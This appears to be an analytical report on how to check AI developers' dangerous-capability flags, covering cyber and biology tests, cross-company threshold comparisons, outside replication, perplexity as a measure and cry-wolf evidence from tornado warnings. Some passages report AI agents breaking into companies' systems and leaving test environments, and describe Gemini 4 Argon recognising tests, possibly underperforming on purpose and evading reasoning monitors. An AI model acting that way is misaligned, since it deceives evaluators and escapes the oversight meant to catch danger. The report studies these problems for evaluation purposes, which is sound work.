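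Incidents outside tests are better evidence of ability than test results, because nobody has simplified the target. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems in the preceding months. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* also mentioned OpenAI models that left their test environment and reached platforms on the open internet. Such incidents can reveal dangerous capabilities that were never flagged, which a review of the flags alone would not find.

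An incident can confirm a flag only if it shows the capability the threshold describes and involves the flagged model. A break-in at a poorly defended company doesn't show that a model can defeat hardened systems, as OpenAI's Critical level requires. Other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, so that incident can't confirm the flag on Astra. The record is also incomplete, because investigators can count only the intrusions that someone notices.

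### Tests that stand in for the danger

In biology, evaluators rely much more on proxy tests, which measure something related to the danger because they can't measure the danger itself. Google notes that causing harm requires the knowledge these tests measure, but that the knowledge isn't enough on its own. A low score is therefore good evidence that a model is harmless, while a high score is only weak evidence that it is dangerous. In the invented example below, 95 percent of dangerous models pass a test. A result is strong evidence if its likelihood ratio is far from 1 in either direction.

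| Share of harmless models that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Likelihood ratio of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

As models become more knowledgeable, more harmless ones pass the test. Eventually the test is saturated, and neither a pass nor a fail is informative. Some biology tests are close to this point. According to METR's account of the trial, by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

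AI models that score well on written tests can also help people solve problems on a computer without helping them in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outperformed experts on some tests. A flag judged by that study would look clearly right, but the laboratory trial leaves open whether it was.

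Hong and colleagues suggest that part of the gap comes from who writes the questions. Experts write them in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Outside testers who examined Gemini 3 Pro for Google similarly found that it could save time for people with technical training, but gave people with less training little help and sometimes hindered them. Knowledge tests may therefore be a better proxy for the danger from trained attackers than from novices. According to METR's account, trials with expert teams will be substantially harder to run, partly because success is harder to define for novel research than for an established procedure.

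There is some evidence that models can improve experts' laboratory work. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes to a procedure for copying DNA that made it 79 times as efficient. Participants in the novice trial attempted similar work, and the group with models finished that task no more often than the internet group. The group with models had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and most of their help had come from older models. Even so, a model that improves an expert's procedure may do little for a beginner.

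Researchers are replacing saturated tests with ones closer to everyday laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) has 20 tasks built from the records of real laboratories. In each task, an AI agent reads everything that was on file when the scientists had to decide what to do, then chooses the next step. *LabBench* grades that choice on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria derived from what the laboratory decided. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria.

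This is less reassuring than it sounds. Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that a model passed too easily, which lowers the scores. They also found that a one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge, so a user who knows enough to give the hint could get much more out of the same model. Some "wrong" answers may also have been reasonable, because the laboratory's own decision may not have been the only good one.

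OpenAI released a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that older tests use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, and so may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that come up in ordinary work. Tests of routine tasks should better indicate how well an agent can work alone, but they still don't measure whether a novice could carry out the agent's advice.

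### Models that recognise a test

A proxy can also fail if the model recognises that it is in a test and behaves differently. The most recent finding concerns Gemini 4 Argon. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz summarises Google's safety report and writes that the model is much more aware of being tested than before. He finds it unclear how much this affects the results, with evidence in both directions. Google examined test awareness and deliberate underperformance as part of its assessment of weapons risks. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had solved only 3 of Google's 11 challenges on situational awareness.

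A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes tests of its conduct unreliable. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Argon rejects an exploit because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". It is hard to tell from this what Argon would do if it saw no sign of researchers. A model may also hide an ability, which is the greater problem for capability flags. Developers can look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but Mowshowitz reports that Argon can often evade such monitoring when it has a reason to. Evading it makes Argon worse at hard tasks, which is somewhat reassuring because the most dangerous tasks are hard.

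When a model can recognise tests, its successes can still confirm a flag, but its failures are weaker evidence of a false alarm. A model that breaks into a hardened system has the ability to do so, whether or not it recognised the test. A verdict of false alarm usually depends on the model's failures, which may have been deliberate. Before evaluators withdraw a flag because of those failures, they need separate evidence that the model was performing at its full ability.

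## Checking a flag against comparable standards

When a model may be hiding an ability, a second team with its own methods can help show whether the first team saw the model's best performance. Results from other developers' models also help by showing how unusual a score is. Both checks require comparable tests, which developers mostly lack. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company's leaders increasingly make important safety decisions without knowing whether competitors follow comparable standards. It cites OpenAI's September 2026 pause in training and testing its most capable models, which put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

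### What has to match

Suppose one developer flags its model for hacking ability and another developer, with a similar model, does not. The models may differ in that ability, but any of these mismatches could also explain why only one was flagged.

| Condition | How a mismatch can mislead |
|---|---|
| Threshold definition | One developer flags what a model can do, the other flags the extra harm it would cause |
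| Version tested | One tests the model without safeguards, the other with them |
| Tasks | One uses single steps of an attack, the other uses complete attacks |
| Elicitation | One trains the model further for the test, the other only prompts it |
| Tools and computing budget | One allows 200 attempts and internet access, the other 10 attempts offline |
| Scoring | One counts a refusal as a failure, the other as a success |
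| Baseline | One compares with the tools of 2021, the other with the AI models of 2023 |

The computing budget alone can reverse a result. A model that solves a challenge on 5 percent of attempts has a 40 percent chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts, and is almost certain to do so in 200. Google allows from 10 to 200 attempts depending on the challenge, so even its own results are comparable only between challenges that allow the same number of attempts.

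Developers' cyber tests vary in most of these ways. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares several. One developer lets the model run commands and Python programs, another builds challenges from its own study of likely threats, and a third uses two public problem sets and a testing program from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues) found that most companies report test results from before or after adding safeguards, but not both. A capability flag concerns what a model can do without safeguards. If a competitor publishes only results with safeguards, a low score may mean that its model lacks the ability or only that it refused to help.

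### Three companies' definitions of cyber danger

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber definitions of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table paraphrases the versions it compares.

| Company and level | What meets the threshold | Type | Stated comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws, so that attacks become easier to scale up | Ability | None |
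| OpenAI, Critical | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or inventing and carrying out new kinds of attack | Ability | None |
| Google, critical level (September 2025) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Outcome | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No cyber threshold | – | – |

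An earlier version of Anthropic's policy described a worrying level of cyber ability but left the exact threshold open. The February 2026 version dropped the category, although Anthropic still tests for cyber ability.

As Anterola and colleagues point out, a model can meet OpenAI's High definition without meeting Google's. Their formula for the harm from one kind of attack shows why:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

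Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year on well-defended companies, 2 percent succeed, and each success causes $5 million in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, and a model that doubles the success rate adds another $100 million. If there were only 100 attempts a year, the same model would add $10 million. The two cases are identical under OpenAI's definition, because the model can do the same things in both, but Google might count only the first as severe.

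Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High level and Google's critical level describe roughly the same harm, so a common definition is feasible for those levels. The other two companies have no equivalent to OpenAI's Critical level. So when OpenAI rated Astra Critical and Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching Google's cyber level, the two statements didn't show which model was more dangerous. The nearest OpenAI equivalent to Google's statement would be a possible High rating.

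Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, so that flags can be compared. Companies could still set stricter thresholds. For cyberattack, the minimum would be an amount of added harm per year. For automated AI research, it would be a break in the trend of AI progress, which they think already covers what all three companies say. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support any number.

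Even for cyberattacks, the estimate of how much harm a model would add depends heavily on how much harm attacks already do. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. A model that raised the total by 1 percent would add $5 billion on the central estimate, $1 billion to $10 billion across the interval, and $166 million on the FBI's figure. California's AI safety law defines a catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1 billion, though that damage must come from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that most of their other inputs are their own illustrative guesses.

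Their estimate also depends on how a developer releases its model. They multiply the harm by a factor that is 1 for public access through a company's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the model. This is sensible for a release decision, but it makes flags harder to compare, because a company could report a lower figure by promising to restrict access. Everyone should set the factor at 1 when checking flags.

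A simpler test of a definition is whether people apply it consistently. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) cites a British government recommendation that observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold. A developer could give five outside experts the same old test results and ask each whether the model met the threshold. If they split three to two, the definition needs revising before anyone uses it to judge a new model.

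### A procedure for checking a flag

A full check of a flag would have five steps:

1. Fix the claim and the pass mark before anyone sees the results.
2. Run the same test on a model known to be weaker and on one known to be stronger.
3. Compare the results with those of human experts and of people who have only the internet.
4. Have an outside team repeat the test.
5. Publish any disagreement between the teams.

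Developers already do parts of this.

| Step | Current practice | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | OpenAI chooses indicative thresholds in advance | Publishing the pass mark before testing |
| Controls | Developers often report an older model's scores | Including a model that ought to pass |
| Human baselines | Google's experts compared Gemini 3 Pro's help with the web; Hong and colleagues ran a trial with novices | Doing this for every flag |
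| Outside repeat | Outside teams run tests of their own | Repeating the developer's test under the same conditions |
| Disagreements | Irregular's less conclusive results on Astra are public | A commitment to publish, whatever the result |

The claim should name the event, the conditions and a result that would count against the flag. For example, a developer might predict that its model, with 100 attempts per challenge and no internet access, will solve at least 20 of 40 new challenges. A score of 20 or more would confirm the flag, fewer than 8 would count as a false alarm, and anything in between would be inconclusive. Without the lower figure, the developer and a critic could disagree about whether a score of 12 counted against the flag.

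In this invented example, a developer and an outside team run the same challenges on three models. Controls show whether the outside team's test works.

| Model | Solved in the developer's test | Solved in the outside team's test |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be weaker | 10% | 9% |
| Known to be stronger | 80% | 45% |
| Flagged | 70% | 40% |

The stronger model lost almost the same share of its score as the flagged model, so the outside team's tools or prompts are probably worse. Someone who saw only the bottom row would suspect a false alarm instead. When the flagged model is the most capable one available, testers have no stronger model to use as a control, but they can have human experts attempt the challenges, which at least shows that they are solvable.

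Outside teams can repeat a test only if they have enough access. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the most access any outside team had to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release was sending it queries with the safety filters off. The longest continuous access was between three and five weeks, and Google capped the number of queries, though at a higher level than for its customers. A team with this access can check an answer to a biology question, but it may not be able to repeat a long attack, such as the 29-hour attack on a browser that OpenAI's experts had Astra carry out, and it can't retrain the model to bring out a hidden ability.

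The terms of an outside review also matter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's plan for outside advice on its safeguards at 25 percent. The developer had promised to seek "input" from experts when it saw fit. The reviewers wanted the developer to specify qualifications in advance and have people who met them verify that the safeguards were sufficient, preferably before the model became dangerous. The same criticism applies to flags, since a developer can ignore an adviser's input.

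### How much a second test adds

In the earlier invented example, a test flagged 140 of 1,000 models, of which 45 were dangerous, so each flag was 32 percent likely to be right. Suppose an outside team gives the 140 flagged models a second test, also with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it will on average flag 40.5 of the 45 dangerous models and 9.5 of the 95 harmless ones. The probability that a model flagged twice is dangerous is 40.5 ÷ 50, or 81 percent. If the second test doesn't flag a model, the probability that it is dangerous falls to 5 percent.

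This gain depends on the two tests producing different errors. If a harmless model passed the first test because it had memorised the answers, it will pass any test that uses the same questions. In the table below, a given share of models get the same result on both tests, and for the rest the second result is independent of the first.

| Share of models whose first result simply repeats | Probability of danger after two flags |
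|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| 25% | 57% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 75% | 37% |
| All | 32% |

An overlap of only a quarter removes about half of the gain. Shared methods can reduce the gain as much as shared questions. If both teams use the same automated grader and it accepts plausible but useless attack plans, both will flag the same harmless models. Both can also miss a dangerous model if they prompt it in the same ineffective way.

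Repeating the developer's test makes the results comparable, but an independent check needs a different test, so an outside team can run both. It can first repeat the developer's test exactly, which would reveal mistakes in running or scoring it. It can then test the same ability with new questions, tools and graders, which gives better evidence of whether the model is dangerous. If the exact repeat matches the developer's result but the new test doesn't, the most likely explanation is a flaw in the original questions.

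### Testing the testers

Medical and chemical laboratories use proficiency testing to find out whether their results are comparable. An organiser sends every laboratory an identical sample, such as water with a known amount of lead, and compares the answers using

z = (laboratory's result − reference value) ÷ accepted spread.

By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one below −3 or above 3 calls for an investigation.

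The same approach could work for AI evaluators. Suppose five teams test one fixed version of a model on the same private challenges, with a reference value of 60 percent and an accepted spread of 5 points.

| Team | Challenges solved | z |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 0.4 |
| B | 58% | −0.4 |
| C | 61% | 0.2 |
| D | 60% | 0 |
| E | 34% | −5.2 |

If Team E belongs to a developer, a low score it gives that developer's own model shouldn't reassure anyone until the team finds out what went wrong. The exercise doesn't have to use an unreleased model, so companies could take part without giving competitors access to their best work.

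The reference value is harder to establish for AI than for a water test, where the organiser knows how much lead it added, because nobody knows a model's full hacking ability. Five teams that all elicit that ability poorly may agree on a figure that is much too low. If one team scores 75 percent and can show that its successes were genuine, its score is a better reference than the average. An organiser could also train a harmless skill into a model so that it appears only after a certain kind of prompting, and see which teams find it.

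Laboratories may also take special care with a sample they know is a test. A developer's best engineers might spend a month on the exercise, whereas a smaller team normally spends a week on a new model. The organiser should therefore require the team's normal staff and schedule, or disguise the exercise as a routine job.

### Comparisons across developers

Having a single organisation test everyone's models avoids many of these mismatches. The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its simulated corporate network, which takes 32 steps to attack, is one of the most useful tests for comparing models from different developers. Anterola and colleagues call results from this test the best public proxy for the multi-step hacking ability that companies' thresholds describe, though not a direct estimate of success in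 real crime. Every agent enters the network by the same fixed route, which makes scores more comparable but means the test doesn't measure how well a model could find its own way in.

Small differences in setup can have a large effect on such a long task. An agent that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time will complete all 32 steps in 19 percent of runs. If better tools raise that rate to 98 percent, it will complete them in 52 percent. A comparison should therefore use the same tools and computing budget for every model, and report the average number of steps completed as well as the share of runs that complete the attack.

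Fixed conditions can also be unfair, since a model may do better with tools that its own developer built. One solution is to test each model twice, once with the common tools and once with the developer's own. The first result is better for comparing models, and the second is a better guide to what a well-equipped attacker could do.

Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation, but none in its assessment of loss-of-control levels. Each of the three sections takes up about a page of the report, which thezvi puts at 217 pages. Tests like these can help check a flag on Argon, but they show how Argon compares with Astra or Claude only if the same team has given those models the same tasks. *LabBench*, which gave Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the same laboratory decisions to make, meets that condition, though it doesn't correspond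 to any company's threshold.

### Existing standards

Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anterola and colleagues cite METR's finding that nine of the twelve policies include capability thresholds and nine set how often the company will test. The thresholds may differ between companies, though, and standards bodies have focused more on how to test and report than on where to set thresholds.

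The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring comparisons. It lets a developer do less testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, based on benchmark scores and what the developer knows about both. The developer must know the reference model well, so it will usually choose one of its own. The provision can justify fewer tests of a model that seems no more dangerous than the reference model, but it can't be used to confirm a flag on a model that seems worse.

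NIST, the American standards agency, published draft guidance in January 2026 on how to choose, run and report automated benchmark tests of language models. Such guidance could remove many accidental differences between cyber tests, but it is of limited use for trials with people, which provide the most direct evidence of uplift.

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. It covers how testers built and scored a test, how they elicited the model's ability, and how well people did on the same questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses STREAM to compare developers' published reports, and argues that publication lets outsiders examine the methods and learn from them. Developers who follow STREAM may still run different tests, but readers can see how they differ. For example, a reader might see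 that one developer gave its model ten attempts and another gave it one, which is often enough to show that the scores aren't comparable.

Developers have also written their own guidance. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) offers initial guidance on what evidence to use when deciding whether a model has met a biological threshold. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an outside evaluation should disclose: the system tested, its tools and test setup, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. This list covers much of what has to match between two flags, but not the threshold definition or the baseline. If every developer followed all of this guidance, test results would be far easier to compare, but readers would still have to work out whether "High" at one company means the same as "critical"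 at another.

### Perplexity as a common measure

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that doesn't depend on any particular danger. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

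log-perplexity = average of −ln(p).

Lower scores are better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes how the company's models became more capable as their scores fell. The middle column below is calculated from the scores, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Ability, according to Pachocki |
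|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could converse fluently |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | A later model produced groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that nobody crosses until people can monitor AI behaviour well enough. The case for perplexity is that it has stayed useful from GPT-2 onward, while ordinary tests become less informative as models improve. It can also indicate that new abilities are likely before anyone knows what to test for. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders took up the idea eight days later and called for the first threshold to focus on monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity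 Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki gave no figure or date for a first limit.

There has already been one comparison between companies. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text and got 0.819. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, as putting this in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores were directly comparable because both companies divide text into tokens the same way.

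Most developers divide text into tokens differently, which distorts comparisons of their per-token scores. Suppose two models predict a 4,000-byte file equally well, and each needs 1,000 bits to correct its predictions. One model divides the file into 1,000 tokens and scores 1 bit per token, while the other divides it into 800 and scores 1.25. Both score 0.25 bits per byte, the unit Suleyman suggests for future comparisons. The choice of text also affects the comparison. OpenAI uses its own internal code, which competitors can't normally see and which may suit OpenAI's models better than theirs.

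A more serious weakness is that perplexity measures only a model's initial training. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step greatly increases what a model can do without improving its score. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores. Between those releases, OpenAI first treated a model as High for biological and chemical weapons, and a limit based only on perplexity would have missed the change. It would also encourage developers to pursue the kinds of progress it doesn't measure.

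Perplexity therefore can't show whether a flag is right, but it could help developers decide when to test. OpenAI has rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cyberattack, so the similar perplexity of Microsoft's MAI-2 is a good reason to test it thoroughly for hacking ability. It isn't enough to justify a flag, because the two companies may have trained their models very differently after the initial stage.

### Secrecy, cost and independence

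Developers have reason to keep some test material secret. If they published their questions, the answers would end up in training data, and detailed threat scenarios might help attackers. An outside body could keep the questions private, run them on every company's models and publish only the scores and methods. Google gave the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro a related protection by not logging or keeping their prompts or the model's answers. But Google also didn't name the testers, which is much harder to justify because readers couldn't judge how qualified or independent they were.

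Commercial and legal secrecy are further obstacles. OpenAI published its perplexity scores even though they show competitors how far it has got. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to do the same, but thinks securities law may prevent this until at least 14 December because the company recently sold shares to the public. Developers can share some details privately instead, and several already do with national AI safety institutes. This lets an institute check a flag, but everyone else has to trust the institute.

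An evaluator that depends on a developer for money and access has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. A common fund paid for by all the large developers would weaken this incentive if someone other than the developers chose the evaluators. The evaluators would still need a right of access, since a company could otherwise decline to invite them back after an unwelcome result. Government institutes don't depend on developers for their income, but they may also need the companies' cooperation to test a model before release.

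Repeated tests are expensive, so developers should save them for decisions the results could change. In the invented example, failing to warn about a real danger counts as a loss of 100, and the developer warns when the probability of danger is above 2 percent. A flag that is 32 percent likely to be right therefore justifies a warning. If a second test doesn't confirm the flag, the probability falls to 5 percent, which is still above the threshold, so the second test wouldn't change the decision to warn.

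A pause in development that costs 20 is different, because it is worthwhile only if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 20 percent. The developer would pause at 32 percent but resume if the second test lowered the probability to 5 percent. Pausing without the second test costs 20. With it, the developer pauses in 36 percent of cases, at an average cost of 7.1, and wrongly continues with a dangerous model in 3.2 percent, at an average cost of 3.2. The total is 10.3, so the test is worth almost half the cost of the pause, provided the model stays under control while the outside team works. If the two tests share a quarter of their results, as in the earlier table, the second test is worth about three-quarters as much.

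## Who is warned, and how false alarms affect their response

Once a developer has run every test worth running, it must decide whether to warn and whom. In the cost-loss rule, both the cost of acting and the loss that acting would prevent depend on who receives the warning, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Recipient | Response to a warning | Cost of responding | Loss prevented if the danger is real | Threshold |
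|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's safety team | Runs more tests and limits access to the model | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Government | Briefs its agencies and the operators of hospitals and power grids | 5 | 250 | 2% |
| Other developers | Recheck their own models and delay a release | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| The public | Stops using some online services for a while | 40 | 200 | 20% |

If testers put the probability of danger at 5 percent, the developer should tell its safety team and the government, but not yet its competitors or the public. The order in which these groups should be warned depends on the danger. If a new model could imitate a relative's voice on the telephone, people could easily protect themselves by hanging up and calling back, so the threshold for warning the public might be among the lowest.

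These thresholds don't account for the possibility that people may take the next warning less seriously after a false alarm. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Most of the evidence comes from weather warnings, and the main studies have conflicting results.

### Do false alarms weaken later warnings?

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, they killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. Warning time had about as large an effect. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by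 doing the reverse. If they are right, the higher warning threshold that forecasters adopted in 2012 may have made little difference to deaths.

However, Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from other areas in ways their analysis did not capture. Two later studies used people's own reports of what they had done.

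| | Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* | Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?* |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Telephone interviews within a month of 17 weather events, 2008–10 | Four online surveys in summer 2016 |
| Participants | 804 people in 17 counties across the United States | 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states |
| False alarms as people saw them | 65% rated their frequency 1 or 2 out of 10 | Average estimate of 39% |
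| Actual false-alarm ratio | Above 50% in most areas | Average of 87–88% |
| Change in the odds of acting when the actual ratio is 10 points higher | −18% (interval −29% to −6%) | +6% (−3% to +15%) in two surveys, +3% (−6% to +13%) in the other two |

The last row is calculated from the published coefficients, with 95 percent intervals. The intervals hardly overlap, so if they are right, chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

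The interval for Trainor and colleagues is probably too narrow. Everyone in a county had the same false-alarm ratio, so the researchers compared only 17 ratios, but they treated the 804 people as independent in their analysis. The 17 events also ranged from a violent tornado in Riley County, Kansas, to false alarms in Tulsa and Denver. People have more reason to shelter from a violent tornado, but the researchers did not adjust for the strength of the storm. A false alarm also raised the county's ratio for that year, which the researchers included in their average. Some of the apparent cry-wolf effect may therefore come from people who sheltered less because they faced less danger.

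The study by Lim and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because it could easily have missed a real effect. It relied on people's memories of tornadoes that may have happened years earlier. Counties averaged only about 12 warnings in five years, so one tornado more or less would change a typical county's false alarm ratio by 8 percentage points. That much noise tends to hide a modest effect. The ratio was also 100 percent for about 30 percent of participants and high for almost everyone else, so the surveys can't show what would happen if it fell to 40 percent.

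Both samples had other limits. Only 11 percent of the households in the telephone sample took part, and two-thirds of the participants were women. Lim and colleagues recruited people through a commercial survey company.

Both studies found that people greatly underestimate how often tornado warnings are wrong. In the online surveys, people's estimates did not correlate with the actual false alarm ratio in their county. In the telephone interviews, trust in local weather providers predicted people's estimates better than the actual ratio did. This makes the cry-wolf effect harder to explain, since people would have to be reacting to a ratio they do not know. They may remember a few warnings rather than an overall rate.

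People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41 percent described a reasonable warning about something that did not happen, and 35 percent described a warning that nobody should have issued. Some in the second group thought forecasters had lied to them. Another 7 percent thought of a siren test or a malfunction.

Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted on a warning, the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. The odds rose by about 8 percent for every 10-point increase in the false alarm rate people perceived. Lim and colleagues call this puzzling, but one possible explanation is that people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more precautions. After a false alarm, 58 percent said they would be more likely to listen to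 the next warning and follow its directions, while 38 percent said they would second-guess it. Some presumably said both. False alarms mostly left people relieved, and no angrier than the warnings had. What people say they will do is weak evidence of what they do, but these answers give little support to the idea that a false alarm makes most people stop listening.

Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and colleagues in which missed tornadoes, as well as false alarms, lowered trust in the National Weather Service. A forecaster who raises the warning threshold to protect public trust may therefore lose some of it by missing more tornadoes.

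### What the disagreement means for a threshold

An invented example shows how much the choice between these studies matters. Suppose 50 of 1,000 storms produce a tornado, sheltering causes a loss of 2, and being caught unprepared causes a loss of 100. The forecaster's evidence is as good as in the earlier example where the two humps were 2 apart. At the highest cut-off, 60 percent of people act on a warning. The table shows the loss that warnings prevent, minus the loss from sheltering.

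| Cut-off | False-alarm ratio | Loss prevented if 60% always act | Loss prevented if false alarms discourage people as much as Trainor and colleagues estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 1,957 | 1,957 |
| 1.0 | 78% | 2,293 | 2,041 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 2,392 | 1,968 |

The lowest cut-off is best if false alarms do not discourage anyone from responding, and the middle one is best if they discourage people as much as Trainor and colleagues estimate. The middle cut-off comes within about 4 percent of the best result in either case. A cry-wolf effect of this size is a reason to raise a low warning threshold somewhat, but not to wait until danger is nearly certain. Lim and colleagues similarly advise forecasters who are undecided about a tornado warning to issue it.

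### Stating a probability

A forecaster can also change what a warning contains. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether people respond better to fewer false alarms or to a stated probability. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the experiment in full.

The researchers had 388 students play the manager of a road maintenance company and analysed the results of 354. On each of 60 winter nights, the students saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 penalty if it froze. By the cost-loss rule, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent. Most students also had advice from a computer program, which recommended salting once the chance of freezing reached 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, depending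 on the group. Half of the students who received advice also saw the probability of freezing.

| Program advises salt at | Freezing nights caught | False-alarm ratio | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 of 18 | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 16 of 18 | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 12 of 18 | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 7 of 18 | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

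The costs are expected costs, so luck with the weather doesn't affect them. The expected cost averaged $1,084 for students who received no advice, and would have been $920 with perfect decisions.

Raising the program's threshold from 20 to 30 percent, without showing the probability, did not significantly change the students' costs, their trust in the forecasts or how often they followed the advice. Showing the probability at the 20 percent threshold almost halved the avoidable cost, and students followed the advice more often. Their trust rose from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, but the increase was not quite statistically significant.

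The experiment found a small cry-wolf effect. Across all the groups that received advice, average trust rose from 2.3 to 2.8 as false alarms became less common. But when the program recommended salt only if the chance of freezing was at least 40 percent, students followed its advice less than at 20 or 30 percent, even though they trusted the forecasts slightly more. This was reasonable, because the program failed to recommend salt on 11 of the 18 freezing nights.

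The participants were students playing for a few dollars, and they saw the outcome of their decision each night. The false-alarm ratio also varied only from 53 to 68 percent, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a system that is rarely wrong. But it is good evidence that reducing false alarms slightly achieves less than stating a probability.

A developer that states probabilities in its warnings should also advise recipients on what to do because, as LeClerc points out, people sometimes treat a probability near zero as no risk. A hospital manager may be reassured to read "There is a 2 percent chance that this model can break into hospital networks," so the developer could add that this chance is high enough for hospitals to install their security updates this week. The phrase "We cannot rule it out" gives recipients neither a probability nor advice. Someone who takes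 it to mean 5 percent will expect the warning to be withdrawn later, but someone who takes it to mean 80 percent will see the withdrawal as a blunder.

### How far the weather evidence applies to AI

Warnings about AI models are too rare for people to form habits from them. A county in the online surveys had about 12 tornado warnings in five years, while the three largest developers together issued six precautionary flags in about a year and a half. People may also never learn that a capability flag was wrong. Google withdrew its flag on Deep Think in a safety report on a different model, which few people will have read. A cry-wolf effect that depends on repeated experience should therefore be weak for now, though one well-publicised mistake could affect opinion more than any single tornado warning does.

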